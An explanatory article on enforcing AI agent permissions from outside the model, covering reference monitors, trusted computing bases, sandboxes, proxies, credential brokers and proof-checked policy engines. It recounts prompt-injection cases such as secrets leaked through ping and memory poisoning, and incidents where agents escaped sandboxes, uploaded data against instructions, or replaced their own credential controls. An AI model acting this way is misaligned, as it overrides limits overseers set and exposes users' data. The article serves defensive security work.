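# Enforcing AI agent permissions at runtime with minimal trusted code

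## What it means to enforce an agent's permissions from outside the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and it chooses its actions step by step to carry out a task someone has set. The model itself only produces text. The software around it scans that text for tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named operation with given arguments. The software runs each call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Through tool calls, an agent can send email, edit files, run commands or query a database.

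Enforcing permissions from outside the model means putting a separate program between the agent's request and its effect. The program checks each proposed action against a policy, a set of rules written in a language with exact semantics, and allows or blocks it. This check belongs at the agent's action boundary, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as the interfaces through which an agent accesses or affects protected resources: file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored state. Under the paper's definition, no security violation has occurred if the model plans a forbidden action but the program blocks it before execution.

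Suppose an employee gives an agent this instruction: "Email the public part of the sales report to Alice, once. Nothing confidential leaves the company." The report has a summary meant for publication, followed by pages of customer names and prices that are confidential. The instruction contains three constraints:

- **Recipient:** the email goes to Alice and nobody else.
- **Number of sends:** the agent sends one email, and a further attempt fails.
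- **Confidentiality:** nothing from the confidential pages goes out.

Permission rules differ in how much information a monitor needs to enforce them. To restrict who an agent can email, the monitor can read the recipient from the call's arguments. To limit how many emails the agent sends, it has to keep a record of earlier calls. Keeping confidential information out of emails is harder still, because a price copied from a confidential page looks like any other number, so the monitor needs some record of where the email's text came from.

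### One call, from proposal to verdict

After the agent reads the report and drafts a summary, the model emits a `send_email` tool call with Alice's address and the text as arguments. Without a monitor, the surrounding software would pass this call straight to the mail service. A monitor stops the call at an enforcement point, where the system holds an action until a verdict arrives. The code that works out the verdict is called the decision point.

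*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps in the team's monitor, FORGE. It first collects three kinds of facts: what the call is (the tool and its arguments), on whose authority the agent is acting (from credentials that the monitor validates), and which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced the call. It then evaluates the policy over those facts. If any rule denies the call, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If some rule allows the call and none denies it, FORGE releases it to the mail service. If no rule applies, FORGE follows a default set by the operator. In the team's customer-service tests, the median time to reach a verdict was under a millisecond.

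When a call is blocked, the agent gets an explanation and may try something else. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that can hold back an effect and release it later, points out that an agent that isn't told about a refusal would carry on as if the effect had taken place. In the example, it would tell the employee that Alice has the summary.

FORGE does not alter how the agent reasons, and its verdict on a call does not depend on why the agent proposed it. Given the same facts, FORGE reaches the same verdict whether the call came from a misunderstanding, a malicious instruction in a document or a sensible plan.

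### The reference monitor

The design is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The usual defence at the time was to put a barrier around the machine and clear every user to the highest level of information on it. That fails against a user who has legitimate access, can write programs and turns hostile. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The panel attached three requirements to any implementation:

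1. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof. A check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case.

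Anderson showed how the requirements work together on GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the period. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is treated as the monitor instead, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

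Whether a monitor is always invoked and tamper-proof depends mostly on its surroundings. *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) illustrates this with an office of untrusted clerks. Each clerk works in a room for his clearance level, the files sit in vaults, and a guard in the hallway escorts clerks only to the vaults they may enter. If the rooms had connecting doors, a clerk without clearance could walk into the Secret office and read what was there, however careful the guard was. Similarly, an agent can bypass even a perfect monitor on its email tool if it can also open a command line and run a mail program there. Preventing such bypasses depends largely on the layer at which the system intercepts actions.

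The US government's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, later made all three requirements a condition of its class B3, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" if the system's owner depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, an operating system kernel often has millions of lines of code, and an attacker who compromises one device driver inside it compromises the security of the whole kernel.

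Size matters because each trusted line is a place where a single bug can void the guarantee, and because this sort of bug tends to stay hidden. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the reason. A flaw that opens an unwanted path causes no trouble in ordinary use, since ordinary users do not try forbidden paths. A broken email tool draws complaints within the hour, while a monitor that wrongly permits one odd form of address may run for years before somebody looks for the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that protection code needs line-by-line inspection, which only a small and simple design allows. (For the smallest monitors it also allows machine-checked proofs.)

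*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandboxing and isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the TCB for an agent. If the system tracks labels on data, the TCB also includes the labels and the code that propagates them. Tools are mostly outside the TCB, except for any parts that enforcement relies on. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, lists each of its trusted parts, including the cryptographic primitives, and explicitly excludes the agent, its model and its application code.

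Such lists show how much other code a small monitor depends on. If a thousand-line decision point runs on a kernel of several million lines, its guarantee depends on both. Keeping the monitor small still helps, because it is the new and specialised part, but this does not reduce the amount of code underneath. Anderson also left several things out of the concept, including user identification, physical security and sound hardware. If somebody has put a stranger's address under Alice's name in the company directory, even a flawless monitor will allow the report to go to the stranger.

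Two further principles from Saltzer and Schroeder govern what the policy should grant. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. The agent in the example needs to read one report and write to one address. It does not need a command line or the rest of the mail archive, and a mistake or an attack can do less harm without them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* retells a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell short of this principle. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping`, a network test, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file could make it read secrets such as API keys and then call `ping` with a domain name that contained them. Looking up that name would send the secrets to the attacker.

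Default deny means that the monitor refuses any action that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it because its mistakes are easier to notice. An omission from an allow-list makes a legitimate action fail, and somebody notices, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions lets an action succeed that should have been forbidden, perhaps unnoticed. If the company adds a tool for sharing files by link and nobody updates the policy, the agent cannot use the tool under default deny. Under a policy that only prohibits confidential email, it can use the tool to publish the whole report. A reference monitor can operate without default deny, and FORGE supports both styles.

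### Why the model stays outside the trusted set

Many deployments write constraints like the employee's three into the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. This makes the model part of the TCB, a role it is poorly suited to.

Proving a monitor correct means comparing its code with an exact specification of which actions it should allow after which histories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that no such specification exists for a language model, and the same is true of a second language model used to judge the first.

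Text that the model reads can also steer it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or email, hoping the model will obey them. *Securing AI agents*, a post by sasylabs, the group behind FORGE, attributes the weakness more to the system's structure than to any particular model's behaviour. The model interprets the operator's rule and the attacker's text in one context and in the same pass, so the attacker's text can influence whether the model applies the rule to that text. If a page of the sales report contains the line "Legal has cleared all figures for release", the model has to weigh that claim, whereas a monitor that looks up the page's label doesn't read it.

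*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems and concludes that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. It attributes this gap to designers of operating systems assuming that a running program may be hostile, whereas builders of agents have treated the model as a cooperative component.

Palumbo and colleagues ran a small test of the difference by asking an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document containing planted instructions to send top-secret files to an outside address. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent leaked in all five trials. With FORGE, it never leaked under any of three policy configurations, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials with a small, older model are enough to show that the mechanism works, but too few to show much about how often prompts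 fail. Prompting failed less often in the same team's larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks. A prompting defence alone let 14.1% of attacks through, and adding FORGE cut that to 0.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

That loss of usefulness supports the main objection to enforcing permissions outside the model, which is that robust models and model-based defences are enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort, slow the agent down and make it less useful. It still argues that the model is not fit to be the only barrier. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so authorisation would depend on how the model interprets them. The model's behaviour also varies between runs,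 and even a model that always gives the same output for the same input can produce a forbidden action once an attacker changes the input. Adding a guard model is not enough either, since the paper cites attacks that get past a model and its guard together.

The point about ambiguity is the weaker half of this reply, because an explicit policy has to resolve the same ambiguity, and the paper admits that nobody yet knows how to ensure that it does so correctly. But a policy resolves it beforehand, in writing, where people can inspect it. The point about varying behaviour is stronger, because a low rate of successful attacks on a benchmark puts no limit on what a new attack will achieve. Anderson said much the same of the teams that tried to break into the computers of his day. When such a team found nothing, the security of the system was still unknown. The paper also conjectures that persistent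 attackers will always get past model-based attempts to separate instructions from data, but the case for an outside monitor doesn't depend on this. Making models more robust is still useful, since a model that seldom proposes forbidden actions leaves the monitor less to block, and the paper favours using both.

### Two obligations, and a question neither settles

sasylabs divides the work of enforcement into two obligations that engineers can discharge separately. Every relevant action must reach the monitor, and the monitor must decide each one as the policy says. If both hold, no action that the policy forbids takes effect, whatever the model does.

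Complete mediation, the requirement that every action reach the monitor, is easy to get wrong. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with some safeguards in the model switched off, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sandbox blocked direct connections to the internet but let the agents use a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could make outside requests on their behalf. Some people conclude from such incidents that no outside control will hold a sufficiently capable agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes more narrowly that mediation was incomplete, while conceding that containment is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Both readings fit the incident, but incomplete mediation is at least something engineers can fix.

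To decide as the policy says, the monitor must evaluate the rules correctly. Palumbo and colleagues add that its record of events, identities and dependencies must match what happened. If the record omits that the agent opened the confidential pages, the monitor can apply the confidentiality rule correctly and still let the prices out.

Even when both obligations hold, the policy may not match what people intended. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a user who has to translate his protection goals into a radically different specification language will make errors. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such errors from their guarantee, and FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the policy does. *Kairos* adds that authorisation often depends on intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions will tend either to block legitimate work or to let attacks through.

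The employee's two sentences do not specify whether Alice works for the company or whether an email that bounces uses up the one permitted send. If Alice does work there, an email to her keeps everything inside the company, and only the words "the public part" rule out sending her the confidential pages. Somebody has to settle both questions before a machine can enforce the instructions, and the monitor will enforce those answers even if the employee would have given different ones.

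## Where an agent's actions are intercepted

The email passes through several layers of software between the model's request and Alice's inbox. The agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and its tools, receives the tool call and may hand it to a separate tool server. Some program then asks the operating system's kernel for a network connection. A web request leaves the company's network, and the mail service accepts it only with a valid credential. An operator can put an enforcement point at any of these places. The choice determines what information the monitor has about an action, which actions can bypass it, and how much code is added to the trusted computing base.

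### A hook inside the agent's process

A hook is code that the runtime calls before running a tool. The hook receives the whole call, so for the email it gets Alice's address and the full text before any program encodes or encrypts them.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that other applications can embed and that checks permissions at this point. A function takes the tool, its arguments, the runtime's state and the policy, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or ask a human. It first refuses a fixed set of unsafe actions and, in read-only mode, any tool that can change something. It then applies the prohibitions for the current run, the host application's rules and the presets of the chosen mode, in that order. If nothing matches, the runtime asks a human when the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and otherwise allows the call. It therefore does not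 deny known tools by default, though it does refuse malformed calls and unknown tools.

A deterministic check is only as reliable as its inputs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent answers customers, and the policy lets it send a reply only if a confidence value in the call's arguments is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so a customer's message can mislead it into entering a higher number. Alice's address is safer to check because the mail service will deliver to the same address that the hook examined.

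Prempti adds a hook to Claude Code that sends each tool call to the rule engine of Falco, an open-source security monitor for servers and containers. The engine returns allow, deny or ask. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes Prempti as an experimental project from the team behind Falco. Grasso notes that the hook receives the call as the agent declares it, but no information about what the resulting program does. If the agent compiles a program and runs it, Falco receives the two commands but no record of the files or connections that the program opens.

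The rules also have to recognise an action from its text. An example rule in Grasso's post searches for strings such as `| bash` to block commands that feed text into a command interpreter. The version published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, also searches for `|bash`, which has the same effect.

An agent may also be able to act through a channel that has no hook. In an August 2026 article, Microsoft reported such a gap in Azure SRE Agent, its agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud systems. The team had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still perform it through another execution channel that bypassed the hooks. Microsoft has since closed the gap.

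The hook may be short, but it depends on the runtime calling it every time. Jin and colleagues treat both the host application and the enforcement code as trusted, and any plugin or library in the same process could interfere with both. Prempti moves the rule engine into a separate service but still relies on Claude Code to call the hook.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate server that receives the agent's tool calls, checks them and forwards the ones it allows. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data, makes it practical for one gateway to check calls to many different tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools with a description and an argument format for each, and the runtime sends its calls in that format. Amazon's AgentCore has such a gateway.

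Like the hook, the gateway receives the email's recipient and body. The gateway runs in its own process, often on another machine, so it doesn't depend on the runtime's plugins. But it has no information about what the agent has read unless those reads also went through the gateway.

Tool calls that the runtime makes directly don't pass through the gateway. According to Microsoft's network documentation, Azure SRE Agent's sandbox runs terminal commands and some MCP servers as local programs, while the agent's runtime has built-in tools and connects to other MCP servers over HTTP. A gateway on the HTTP connections alone would not intercept terminal commands or calls to the local servers and built-in tools. Agentao avoids this gap by keeping MCP tools and local tools in one registry and applying the same permission check to both.

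A gateway also depends on each tool doing what its description implies. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after the team had approved it, and that the protocol had no mechanism to detect the change. If the email tool gained an optional field for blind copies, a rule that checks only the main recipient would approve an email blind-copied to a competitor. The gateway could refuse any call with a field that isn't in the approved description, but it would not detect a tool whose behaviour changed while its description stayed the same.

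A gateway adds its own code, including its protocol parser, to the trusted set. It also adds any part of a tool that a rule relies on to carry out the call as written.

### The operating-system kernel

Every program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. A check in the kernel therefore also covers programs the agent writes itself, whose actions a hook cannot intercept. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS are kernel features that remove permissions from a process and the programs it starts.

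Nono, an open-source sandbox from the company nolabs, uses both. Its version for the LangChain Deep Agents framework creates a child process for each command, applies the restrictions there and only then runs the command, according to PyPI's *OS-enforced sandbox backend for LangChain Deep Agents*. Nono's documentation says it has no function for widening the permissions afterwards. In the standard example in nolabs' *nono*, a coding agent can read and write its current directory but cannot see the user's cloud credentials or the rest of the disk.

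When the mail program sends the email, the kernel receives only a request to connect to some address, followed by bytes written to a socket, which is the program's end of a network connection. The program has usually encrypted those bytes already, so the kernel cannot distinguish a message to Alice from a message to a competitor.

The kernel can, however, control which files the agent reads. If the employee saves the public summary as a separate file and the sandbox grants access to only that file, the agent has no confidential prices to leak, whatever it writes to Alice. If the summary and the prices are in the same file, the kernel can only grant or refuse access to the whole file.

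Coverage also depends on the kernel version. According to an early release of nono, Landlock can restrict file access from Linux 5.13 and TCP connections from 6.7. Restricting TCP alone does not block most domain name lookups, which use UDP, so it would not have stopped the leak through `ping` from Claude Code. The restrictions also apply only to the sandboxed process and its children. If a mail program is already running outside the sandbox and accepts requests from inside, it will send the email with its own permissions.

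This approach adds the kernel and the program that sets up the sandbox to the trusted set, although the kernel is already trusted on most machines. Containers share a kernel with other work, and Microsoft was unwilling to rely on a shared kernel for code written by a model. It runs each agent's tools in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so the separation depends mainly on the virtualisation layer.

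An operator also has to check that the restrictions are active. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for sandboxed agents, uses Landlock to control file access. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell by default starts the sandbox even if the kernel lacks Landlock, and only logs a high-severity warning. A stricter setting prevents the sandbox from starting without Landlock.

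### A proxy on outgoing traffic

An egress proxy is a server that relays an agent's outgoing network traffic. Programs usually read the proxy's address from environment variables, which an agent can ignore. OpenShell therefore gives each sandbox a separate network whose only route leads to the proxy. The proxy allows a connection only if the policy lists the destination, the port and the program that opened the connection.

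This kind of control would have stopped one of the failures in Microsoft's article. The Azure agent needed the text in a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. Its prompt included an instruction not to send data out, but the network didn't block the upload. No attacker was involved, and the image was only test data.

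When the agent sends the email, the proxy receives a web request to the mail service. By default, once OpenShell has approved the connection, it relays the contents without reading them. If the operator declares the destination to be a web API, the proxy also checks each request's method and path, which is often enough to tell sending an email from reading one. But a typical mail API puts the recipient and text in the request's body, so a rule on method and path can't distinguish an email to Alice from one to a stranger.

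The proxy must decrypt requests to read them. OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the programs inside trust it, so the proxy can terminate their encrypted connections. The trusted set therefore includes the policy engine, the proxy's encryption code and HTTP parser, and the authority's private key.

Some traffic bypasses these checks by design. OpenShell handles requests to the language model before it consults the policy engine. To keep that exception narrow, the proxy blocks programs from reusing the same connection for anything else. In Azure SRE Agent, customers can route the sandbox's traffic through their own virtual network, but calls from the runtime still leave from Microsoft's addresses. If the email tool ran in the runtime, a firewall on the customer's network would never receive the request to the mail service.

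When OpenShell inspects requests, its default mode is `audit`, which logs violations of the request rules but still forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends this mode for testing rules before enforcing them, but an operator who leaves it on has no protection against forbidden requests. Microsoft's article says outgoing access is denied by default, but its documentation of network modes lists "Unrestricted" as the default and recommends it only for short-lived development and test work.

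### The holder of the credentials

The mail service accepts a request only if it carries a credential, such as an access token. In credential brokering, the agent gets only a stand-in for this credential, and a trusted proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real one into requests that the policy approves.

For the email to Alice, Azure SRE Agent's version would work as follows:

1. The mail tool asks for a token in its usual way and receives an opaque handle.
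2. It puts the handle in its request to the mail service, where the token would normally go.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and that no request has used it before.
4. If every check passes, the proxy inserts a short-lived token and sends the request. The token never enters the sandbox.

Microsoft did not have to rewrite programs such as `git` for this, since they still request credentials through their normal paths.

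According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, Nono also gives a tool a "phantom" credential and keeps the real one outside the sandbox, for example in the operating system's keychain. It can combine this with a separate sandbox for each tool. In an example from nolabs, the agent may run GitHub's command-line program only to list or view issues, and the proxy separately restricts the token to read requests under the issues path of one repository. If a flaw in the program allowed other actions, the restriction on the token would still apply.

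A list of approved destinations cannot by itself prevent the misuse of stolen credentials. An agent that works on code has to reach GitHub, which is also where a thief would use a stolen GitHub token. A handle that works for only one operation on one repository is of little use to the thief.

Brokering also helps with complete mediation. An agent may find an unexpected route to the company's mail service, but the service will reject its request if it has no credential, so the operator doesn't have to foresee every route. Brokering does not protect services that need no credential, such as the text-recognition site, or prevent the agent from using credentials it finds elsewhere. In one of Microsoft's cases, the Azure agent found a customer's secret in a code repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes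 recognised secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

The broker may also insert a valid token into a harmful request. If it checks only the destination and the operation, it will authenticate an email that sends confidential prices to a stranger. Single-use handles also do not stop the agent from sending an email twice when the employee said "once", because a second call to the email tool gets a second handle.

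Whether a system brokers a credential depends on how people set it up. The Nono profile in VSHN's *Sandboxing AI Sessions* puts a GitHub token into the sandbox as an environment variable, where any program inside can read it. To limit the damage, VSHN recommends a token with read-only permissions. Microsoft's security overview for Azure SRE Agent is not fully consistent about whether tools handle tokens. It describes a separate identity service that issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, but also states that tool code never handles tokens directly.

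The broker and its store of secrets become part of the trusted set. They need particular care because anyone who takes over the broker can use every credential it holds.

### The semantic gap

The employee's rules refer to Alice, to one email and to confidential material. The kernel deals in files, sockets and bytes. This distance between the terms of a rule and what an enforcement point can observe is the semantic gap. It differs for each of the three constraints:

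| Enforcement point | Only to Alice | Only once | Nothing confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Reads the address in the call | Needs a count of earlier calls | Needs a record of where the text came from |
| Gateway | Reads the address in the call | Needs a count, and misses sends by other routes | Needs that record, including reads that bypassed the gateway |
| Kernel | Cannot tell recipients apart | Cannot tell one email from several | Can deny access to a confidential file |
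| Network proxy | Has to decrypt and parse the request's body | Can count requests to the send operation | Cannot infer the source of a number from the request |
| Credential broker | Has to parse the request's body | Can count the sends it authenticates | Cannot infer the source of a number from the request |

A proxy can narrow the gap by decrypting the request, decoding the message and extracting the recipients, but it then needs a parser for each mail service's format, and every parser adds trusted code. Each parser also has to interpret the message exactly as the mail service does. Otherwise, the proxy could read an unusual address as Alice's while the service delivers the message to somebody else.

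*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with ordinary computers, where each layer has rules suited to what it handles. The operating system restricts which directories a browser may write to, and the browser decides which cookies go to which site. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level actions, without such layers in between. The paper treats the choice of which layer should enforce a policy as an unsolved problem, even when the policy is correct. Tool calls provide the most information about what an action means, but an agent can also cause effects in other ways. Checks in the kernel or the network cover more of these effects but have less information about each.

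### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Anderson's second requirement was that the monitor be tamper-proof. The threat comes from the agent's tools, especially any that run commands. On an ordinary computer, programs running under the same user account can generally change each other's files and stop each other's processes. A monitor running under the agent's account is open to the same interference, and one running in the agent's process also shares the agent's memory.

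In an early Microsoft test, Azure SRE Agent replaced the system that was supposed to control its credentials with its own, apparently just to finish its task. Its short-lived GitHub token had expired, and the credential software was on a filesystem it could read. The agent studied the source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens for later use. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the agent's process would not have helped, since the agent could inspect, change or stop them.

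The company then moved the tools and all code written by the model into the microVM. The model's reasoning loop, the policy code and the credential system stay outside and share no filesystem with the microVM. The agent may install packages and start any program there. Code in the microVM can reach the trusted runtime only through a narrow interface.

Prempti is weaker in this respect. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* confirms that it runs under the user's own account and keeps custom rules in the user's home directory. Prempti's default rules check for attempts to tamper with hooks and sandbox settings, but only in declared tool calls. The agent could compile a program that edits the rule files, and Prempti would receive only the command that started it. Grasso therefore recommends using Prempti in addition to a sandbox. A kernel rule that makes the rule files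 read-only for the agent would block such edits.

OpenShell has several defences of this kind. The agent runs under a separate account without administrator rights, and system directories are read-only, so it cannot replace trusted programs or change which certificates they accept. A system-call filter prevents it from reading or altering other processes' memory. The proxy also records a fingerprint of each program on first use and refuses that program's connections if the file later changes, but this does not detect a program that was malicious from the start.

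Even when the monitor is separated from the agent, an attack can come through the interface between them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted base, so the monitor must handle any request the agent can construct, just as a kernel must handle any system call from a hostile program. An attack can also work through data that the system trusts. In one case from the paper, instructions in a web page or document were saved in the ChatGPT app's memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The attack didn't require changing the app's code, because the app treated its stored memories as the user's own preferences.

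### Covering every path

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to span several enforcement points if together they check every relevant action and cannot be bypassed. For the email, a gateway could check the recipient and count the sends. A kernel sandbox and a network proxy would block other ways out, and a broker would release the mail credential only for requests that the gateway had approved. These simpler controls would force the email through the gateway, the only point that can apply the employee's rule about Alice. However, they also have to be trusted. If the network proxy fails, the agent may be able to send the report somewhere else, even if the gateway works perfectly.

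In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a shared service inside the boundary gave agents access that their sandboxes were meant to deny. Complete mediation therefore has to cover whatever other services do at an agent's request. The operator can check those actions too, or replace the service with one that does less. Otherwise the whole service becomes part of the trusted computing base.

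The same problem can arise with ordinary tools. Suppose the agent can also create calendar events, and the calendar service emails the notes to everyone invited. The agent could then put the sales report in an invitation to a stranger. The gateway would receive a permitted calendar call, and the calendar service would send the email from its own server, outside the agent's sandbox and network proxy. To enforce the employee's instruction, the operator has to treat creating an event as a way of sending email. The operator has to check for effects like this whenever someone adds a tool or an existing service gains a feature.

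## How the deciding code is kept small and proved correct

Covering every path takes a lot of code for protocol parsers, network proxies, sandbox set-up and a credential broker. The code that applies the employee's three rules can be far shorter if engineers keep it separate.

### A decision function without side effects

The usual design puts the decision in a pure function, whose result depends only on its inputs and which changes nothing outside itself. This function takes the monitor's current state and a request, and returns a verdict and a new state. Separate code, called adapters, does everything else. It captures each call, translates it into the function's input format, and runs the tool if the verdict is "allow".

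If the agent may send only one email, the state can be a count of emails sent. Given a count of 0 and a request to email Alice, the function returns "allow" and a new count of 1. Given a count of 1 and another request, it returns "deny" and a count of 1. The function opens no connections and reads no files, so a tester can run it on any state without sending an email, and a proof about it doesn't have to model the mail service.

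Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a monitor this way and tried it on nearly the employee's own task: send the public fields of a private report to Alice, at most once. The core is written in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, and runs as a separate process. Python adapters connect it to the tools. A send goes through these steps:

1. The agent names the text and the address by handles, which are identifiers for values the system has stored. It therefore cannot submit the private report and claim that it is the summary.
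2. The core looks up the stored values and checks the text's label and origin, the recipient, and how many sends remain.
3. If every check passes, the core records the send as used.
4. Only then does the adapter call the mail tool. It reports the result to the core before the agent can use it.

The employee did not specify whether an email that bounces uses up the one permitted send. Here it does, because the system counts the email before the mail tool sends it. The reverse order would be riskier. If the system crashed after the mail tool sent the email but before counting it, the agent could send another.

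Returning the new state together with the verdict matters when an agent proposes several calls at once. Agentao's permission function returns only a verdict. In the loop that Jin and colleagues publish, the runtime decides every call the model proposes in a turn, runs the allowed ones, and then updates its state. As the loop is written, if the model proposed two emails together, a rule that checked the state for earlier sends would find none and allow both. Agenra uses a lock to make each call finish before the next begins. Its proofs assume one call at a time, so the limit of one email depends on the lock as well as on the core.

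### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof about the decision function covers every possible input, unlike a test, which covers only some. The engineer states a theorem about the function and writes a proof, and the proof assistant's kernel, a small program at its centre, checks every step. One of Agenra's theorems is that no permission is ever used more often than its limit allows, whatever calls the agent proposes, in any order. The proof is by induction. The count of uses starts within the limit, an allowed call raises it only if it will stay within the limit, and a denied call doesn't change it.

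*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves similar properties for a Lean policy engine that monitors agents running shell commands. A denied action leaves the security state unchanged, adding a permissive rule cannot override another rule's denial, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

These measures still leave some things to trust, including that the specification is right. Agenra's original policy for the report task required the email's text to carry a public label, but did not require it to come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. The core could enforce that policy perfectly and still let other public text go to Alice. When the team replayed calls captured from its agent trials, the original policy allowed five such sends. Adding a rule about the text's origin blocked all five.

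The kernel also has to be sound, but the proof's author does not have to be reliable. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used Claude Code to help generate the theorems and proofs for a development of about 31,600 lines in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Isabelle checked every proof, so any mistake the model made in one would have caused the check to fail. Isabelle cannot check whether a definition captures what people mean by a leak, so a person still had to compare the paper's definitions and theorems with their Isabelle versions. As AI makes proofs easier to write, this kind of reading is likely to become a larger share of the work. A proof can also contain a gap that its author has told the proof assistant to accept, or rest on an extra axiom, but Agenra's build rejects both.

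After Lean's kernel accepts a proof about a function, a compiler turns the function into machine code and a runtime executes it. A bug in either can make the program behave differently from the function in the proof. Bugs in the Python adapters matter just as much. If an adapter gave the core Alice's address to check but passed a different address to the mail tool, the report would go to the wrong person even though every theorem was still true.

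### seL4 as a yardstick

The standard measure of how much work such proofs take is seL4, an operating-system microkernel. A microkernel is a kernel cut down to jobs such as managing memory, scheduling programs and passing messages between them. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues used the Isabelle proof assistant to prove that the kernel's C code behaves as an abstract specification prescribes.

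The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team first proved that a detailed executable specification, derived from a Haskell prototype, matched the abstract specification, and then that the C code matched the executable specification. Testing and use had turned up 16 defects by the time the team began verifying the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

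Even then, the team had to assume that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache handling and hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled binary, which removed most of the need to trust the compiler.

seL4 gives a sense of how small Anderson's fully analysable monitor has to be. At about 23 lines of proof per line of C, a system the size of GCOS III would have been out of the question. A decision function for tool calls is an easier target than a kernel, since it has no interrupts to handle and no memory to manage by hand. A TLS-terminating proxy or a parser for every mail service is not such an easy target, which helps to explain why the proofs for agents so far concentrate on the decision.

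### How Cedar connects a proof to production code

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing access-control policies, and its open-source engine decides whether a policy allows a request. Its engineers wanted fast code in an ordinary programming language without a proof on the scale of seL4's. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe their method, which they call verification-guided development:

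1. Engineers write an executable model of the engine in Lean, aiming for clarity over speed.
2. They prove properties of the model.
3. They write the production engine separately in Rust, with the data structures and optimisations that production code needs.
4. A generator produces random policies, requests and data about users and resources. A test program feeds each case to both the model and the Rust engine and reports any difference in their answers. This is differential testing.
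5. For parts without a model, such as the parser, they test general properties on random inputs. Printing a parsed policy and parsing it again, for example, should give the same policy back.

Cedar's developers proved that its decision code allows a request only if at least one policy explicitly permits it and none forbids it. The order of the policies and any duplicates don't affect the decision. Cedar also has a validator, which checks a policy against a description of the application's data before the policy is used. The developers proved that a policy that passes this check will not cause a type error during evaluation, such as comparing a number with a name. A few other errors, including arithmetic overflow, remain possible.

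Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator. Random testing, of both kinds, found 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

People reason about a Lean model of about 1,700 lines, with about 5,700 lines of proofs, while the production Rust has roughly 25,000 lines. The theorems hold for the model, and tests give strong evidence that the Rust engine agrees with it. But a discrepancy that appears only on one very unusual policy could go undetected through millions of random tests, and the test generator has to produce policies that actually apply to the requests it pairs them with.

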